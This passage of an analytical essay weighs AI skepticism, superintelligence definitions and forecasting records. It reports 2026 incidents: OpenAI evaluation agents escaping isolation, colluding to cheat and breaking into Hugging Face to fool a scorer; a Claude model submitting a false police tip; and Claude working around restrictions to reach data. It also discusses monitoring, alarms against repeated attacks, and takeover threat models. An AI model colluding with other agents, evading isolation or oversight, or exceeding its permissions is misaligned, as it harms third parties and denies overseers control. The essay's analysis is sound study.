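| A failure survives several generations of models despite training aimed at it | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 80% |
| AI proves a famous theorem decades before experts expected it | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 25% |

Someone who saw both the stubborn failure and the theorem would multiply the odds by both ratios and end up at 57 per cent. Other people will prefer other numbers, but it is hard to find defensible ones that make the viral blunder important evidence. A tenth screenshot of a blunder adds almost no evidence, because after the first one everyone expects more, whatever they think about the limits of AI.

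Few of the well-known failures clearly belong in the second row. Two models from early 2026 got every car-wash-type question right in Li and colleagues' pairs. Companies have worked on hallucination for years, but the share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell by more than half between late 2025 and autumn 2026, so that failure is shrinking. Distraction by irrelevant numbers is a better candidate because it appeared in models from 2024 and again in models from April 2026. However, nobody outside the companies knows whether companies trained against it, and the newest models may no longer have the problem. The inability to keep learning after release has lasted longest.

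### The record of predicted limits

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that the scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding. He also argued that larger models had become better at predicting words without a matching improvement in truthfulness or common sense. He now says the essay was about the limits of pure scaling.

The headline of his 2022 essay was a badly misleading forecast of what AI would be able to do in 2026. ChatGPT came out eight months after the essay, and GPT-4 within about a year. His narrower claim about scaling held up better, but only for a while. OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly moved for almost three years after GPT-4. They improved quickly again in 2026, but OpenAI credits research as well as more computing, so the recovery wasn't due to scaling alone.

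Marcus has also made predictions that are easier to check, which is to his credit. In mid-2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description
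- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check

The last of these already looks close to lost, because in September 2026 Claude agents did it for Fermat's Last Theorem, which has one of the hardest proofs. The one about the cook looks much safer. In May 2026 he also predicted that Claude Mythos would score below 20 per cent, and perhaps below 10, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online freelance projects that AI can complete to an acceptable standard. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025, so he could be right even if the score had tripled.

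Professional forecasters did no better than Marcus's headline on some questions. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025. They were not necessarily careless, because events with that probability should happen about once in 43 tries. People also quote this forecast because it failed, so a fair assessment would have to score all the forecasts in the tournament.

Some people who expected rapid progress have a good record. Williams notes that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, about AI up to 2026, has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*. Others have a bad record, including Musk, who forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sceptics have been wrong more often about specific abilities, especially ones that software can check, but AI has not become generally superior to people by any of the optimistic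 dates that have passed so far.

Williams derives a more careful scepticism from this record. Such a sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people do, and doubts only the speed and scale of what comes next. Williams leans towards this view but says that none of the arguments for it is decisive. The failure of earlier predictions that AI would hit a wall doesn't show that it never will. Marcus calls the assumption that rapid growth will continue the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after the parent who sees a baby double in weight in four months and assumes that it will go on doubling.

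### What researchers think

The largest survey to ask this question directly came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an American scientific society. Fortune (2025) reported the results that March. According to TechSpot, 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, a lower standard than superintelligence. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that about 60 per cent expected human-like reasoning to need methods that are at least half symbolic, which is closer to Marcus's view than to that of the AI companies.

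These answers came before the Olympiad gold medals, the proofs of 2026, and METR's evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up. The same researchers might answer very differently today, since views in the field can change quickly. When AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, their middle estimate of when AI would beat people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier.

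The phrase "current approaches" was also ambiguous. In early 2025, some respondents would have taken it to include reinforcement learning and tools, while others would have counted those among the new ideas that were needed. A researcher could also agree with the majority and still expect superintelligence fairly soon, as Sutskever does, with his estimate of five to twenty years.

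## Could a system that makes simple mistakes still be superintelligent or dangerous?

Suppose companies can't fix the unevenness, and their next systems are even better at mathematics but still occasionally give absurd advice. Whether such a system counts as superintelligent depends largely on how the term is defined, while whether it is dangerous depends on what it can do and how much its mistakes hinder it. People on both sides tend to confuse these two questions. A critic may take a silly answer as proof that there is nothing to fear, and a believer may take a frightening incident as proof that superintelligence is close.

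### Does superintelligence allow silly mistakes?

A system that outperforms every mathematician but makes mistakes about simple errands does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, mainly because mathematics is only one field. If it also outperformed the best scientists, lawyers, engineers and diplomats, a weakness confined to errands would not disqualify it, because the definition requires superiority in "virtually all domains", not in every one.

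The weakness might extend beyond errands, though. Models get the car wash question wrong because they miss a requirement that nobody states, and diplomats and managers often deal with unstated requirements. A system that often missed them would probably do badly in many fields. The error rate matters too, since a system that misjudged one errand in a thousand would still do better than people who misjudged five.

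*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk that Yudkowsky co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses as strict a definition of superintelligence as he did in 2016. It requires AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. But the extinction risk it describes has little to do with an AI's ability to run errands, so a system could fail the definition and still have the abilities that worry Yudkowsky and his colleagues.

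People have blind spots too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them, because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. The bat-and-ball puzzle is closer to the car wash question. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many clever people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

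A highly intelligent system can still make absurd errors, and those errors may be harmful. People have had thousands of years to learn about human blind spots and work around them. Carpenters, for example, measure a plank instead of trusting their eyes. Nobody has that much experience with AI's blind spots, which also change with each new model.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that it makes no sense to ask whether humans or machines are more intelligent, because there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing. In their view, human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and learns continuously by acting, whereas a model between prompts is a static mathematical object. A model can outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract and be hopeless at something any child can do.

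The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point this intelligence will exceed ours. His comparison between models is fair, because the newer one is better at nearly everything. His conclusion about surpassing people is less secure, since a model's average ability could keep rising while a few abilities stayed poor.

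Bostrom's definition doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, so the objection doesn't refute it. He compares people and machines one domain at a time, and a system far ahead in virtually all of them would qualify even if no single number could express its intelligence. Riemer and Peter's objection is stronger against claims that AI is, for example, 90 per cent of the way to human level.

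### When many attempts are enough

A system that makes simple mistakes could still be dangerous if it is good at the things that matter in a conflict. In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano considered what advantages AI systems might have in a conflict with humanity, including hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human preferences and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. Skill at AI research could matter as much as anything on his list, because a system with that skill could help build successors with the other abilities.

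Some of these skills are dangerous even in a system that usually fails. Suppose an AI system succeeds in only 5 per cent of its attempts to break into a computer network. An employer would fire a person with that record. But the calculation that applied to the search for proofs applies here too. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

The attacker can throw away the failures, while the defender has to stop every attempt. This advantage depends on conditions that often don't hold.

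The attempts have to be independent. If the system can find no flaw in half of all networks and gets into the others 10 per cent of the time, its average is still 5 per cent. But 100 attempts on one randomly chosen network will get it in only about half the time, because every attempt on the secure ones fails. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a real example of such a limit. Before July 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks in a difficult hacking test had never been solved by any of the company's models, though some of those tasks may have no solution.

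Each attempt also has to use few resources. Software can run thousands of small AI research experiments, but nobody trains a leading model 100 times to pick the best version.

The system, or whoever runs it, must be able to recognise success. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. Someone trying to manipulate an election may not know for months, and by then it is too late to pick the best of 100 attempts.

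Finally, failures must not ruin the plan. The table shows what happens to the original 5 per cent attacker if a failed attempt can raise an alarm that ends the whole attack.

| Chance that a failed attempt raises the alarm | Chance of getting in within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |

Even a fairly unreliable alarm is therefore very useful. LeCun's argument about errors that can't be repaired also applies to a plan with many steps and no second tries. If each of ten steps works 95 per cent of the time, all ten will work only about 60 per cent of the time. The argument from repeated attempts is therefore much more convincing for cyberattacks and research than for a long political plot, which one blunder could expose.

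### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages and helped each other cheat. About 700 joined the attack, although early accounts described only one agent. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

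The attack was skilful but based on a mistake. The agents had already found a way to get the test answers, but they had read about how the test was scored and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI was using a version of the scorer that didn't make this check, and it says the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

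The agents weren't well organised either, and they got in the way of each other's work. One hesitated because it suspected that the attack was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent, which had no authority, told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part. But by pooling their work, the agents achieved far more than one could have alone, despite making plenty of errors.

Before these details came out, Riemer and Peter wrote that the model "learned nothing from what it did" because its weights stayed the same. That is true of the model, but the agents left each other notes and later agents built on what earlier ones had discovered, so the group got better at the attack.

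Some people see the incident mainly as a sign of growing capability. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over.

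Those are large omissions, and nobody can measure whether something is 50 per cent of the way to a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test. Still, Cotra's comparison with earlier cheating doesn't depend on her percentage. The earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test or opening a file it shouldn't have seen, whereas this one involved hundreds of agents working together for days.

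Riemer and Peter call the incident "a gross failure of security governance" and say that talk of an agent going rogue excuses OpenAI's engineering. There is good evidence of a security failure. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI admits that one team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and that the company wasn't running its usual monitoring on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

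Weak security doesn't rule out growing capability. The same lapses would have done little harm in 2023, when models couldn't have exploited them, and the same agents might have achieved nothing under proper monitoring. OpenAI also found that the setup it uses for the public ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack its surroundings. That is a big improvement, but some attacks will still get through if there are enough runs. If the rate fell from one run in ten to one in 1,000, 10,000 runs would still include about ten attacks. Even a few can matter, because a single agent's message was enough to start the July collaboration.

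### The false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). On a site that collects information about unsolved killings, it filled in the form as someone who might know something. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) adds that the instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, and that the model seemed to be producing example content without intending to deceive.

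This looks similar to the car wash failure, since nobody told the model that real detectives might read the form. The tip did little damage because the site had marked it as spam. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay they called "unacceptable".

The media scholar Nolan Higdon argued in Random Lengths News in October 2026 that the danger comes from unintelligent systems that people have put in charge of important decisions, and that fear of superintelligence makes the technology seem more capable than it is. The incident fits his argument. Claude could send the tip without superhuman skill because it had permission to use the web and poorly understood what it was doing. The same combination could do serious harm in a hospital or a benefits office.

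Higdon also applies the argument to Hugging Face, where it works less well. Finding unknown flaws in widely used software is hard, and people who can do it earn high salaries. The agents were very good at getting into systems but bad at judging whether they should, or whether it would help them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data it wasn't supposed to have. In such cases, a simple mistake can make a capable system more dangerous, because the system applies its skill to something nobody wanted done.

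### Direction, speed and policy

The philosopher Dan Williams, a sceptic who accepts that AI is progressing rapidly, expects something like the uneven system imagined here. In a November 2026 essay, he doubts three forecasts: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. He argues that the best objections count only against the forecasts' speed and scale, not their direction. If those objections are right, self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence "more uneven and less powerful", and the changes more gradual.

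Correctly predicting that AI will improve is a modest achievement, since almost everyone expects it to, and a forecast without a date is hard to refute. Speed also matters a great deal to governments, because slow change gives them time to correct their mistakes. But Williams still expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in much less time. He makes this prediction in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, where he also stresses how uncertain everything else is.

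Williams concludes that sceptics have to allow for being wrong, and that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. A government that agreed could think rapid progress to superintelligence is unlikely and still pay to prepare for it, as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They expect the big economic effects to take decades, because developing AI methods, building useful applications and getting people to adopt them proceed at different speeds. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today's and a growing share of people's work consists of controlling it.

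"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments should focus on resilience, so that society can absorb failures and recover, and on reducing uncertainty about what AI is doing. It opposes drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, it argues, these measures will make AI's ordinary harms, such as inequality, much worse.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly all of this, including the slow spread of AI and the idea that people can rely on control without alignment (giving a system the right goals). The events of July give some support to each side on control. Better monitoring would probably have caught the agents, but one of the world's leading AI companies hadn't switched it on. The events also support the AI Futures Project's view on slow adoption. OpenAI never meant to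 release the model mainly responsible, so the caution of hospitals and banks about buying AI offered no protection. Nor would it protect against an AI system that did research inside a company.

The two camps could still agree on quite a lot. After Anthropic's disclosures, White House officials said that AI companies must report and correct security incidents, the Khaleej Times reports. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can support such a rule because it reduces uncertainty, and someone who fears a takeover can support it because it may give early warning. Higdon wants legal limits on where organisations may use AI, which would have helped somewhat with the police tip but not with Hugging Face.

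Christiano disagrees most with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether to slow AI development. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and says they should probably slow down now, until they have the security to stop later if they must. Narayanan and Kapoor would see a slowdown imposed for that reason as a drastic step that could do more harm than the technology. Neither argument depends on whether today's AI systems are capable or still unreliable at errands.
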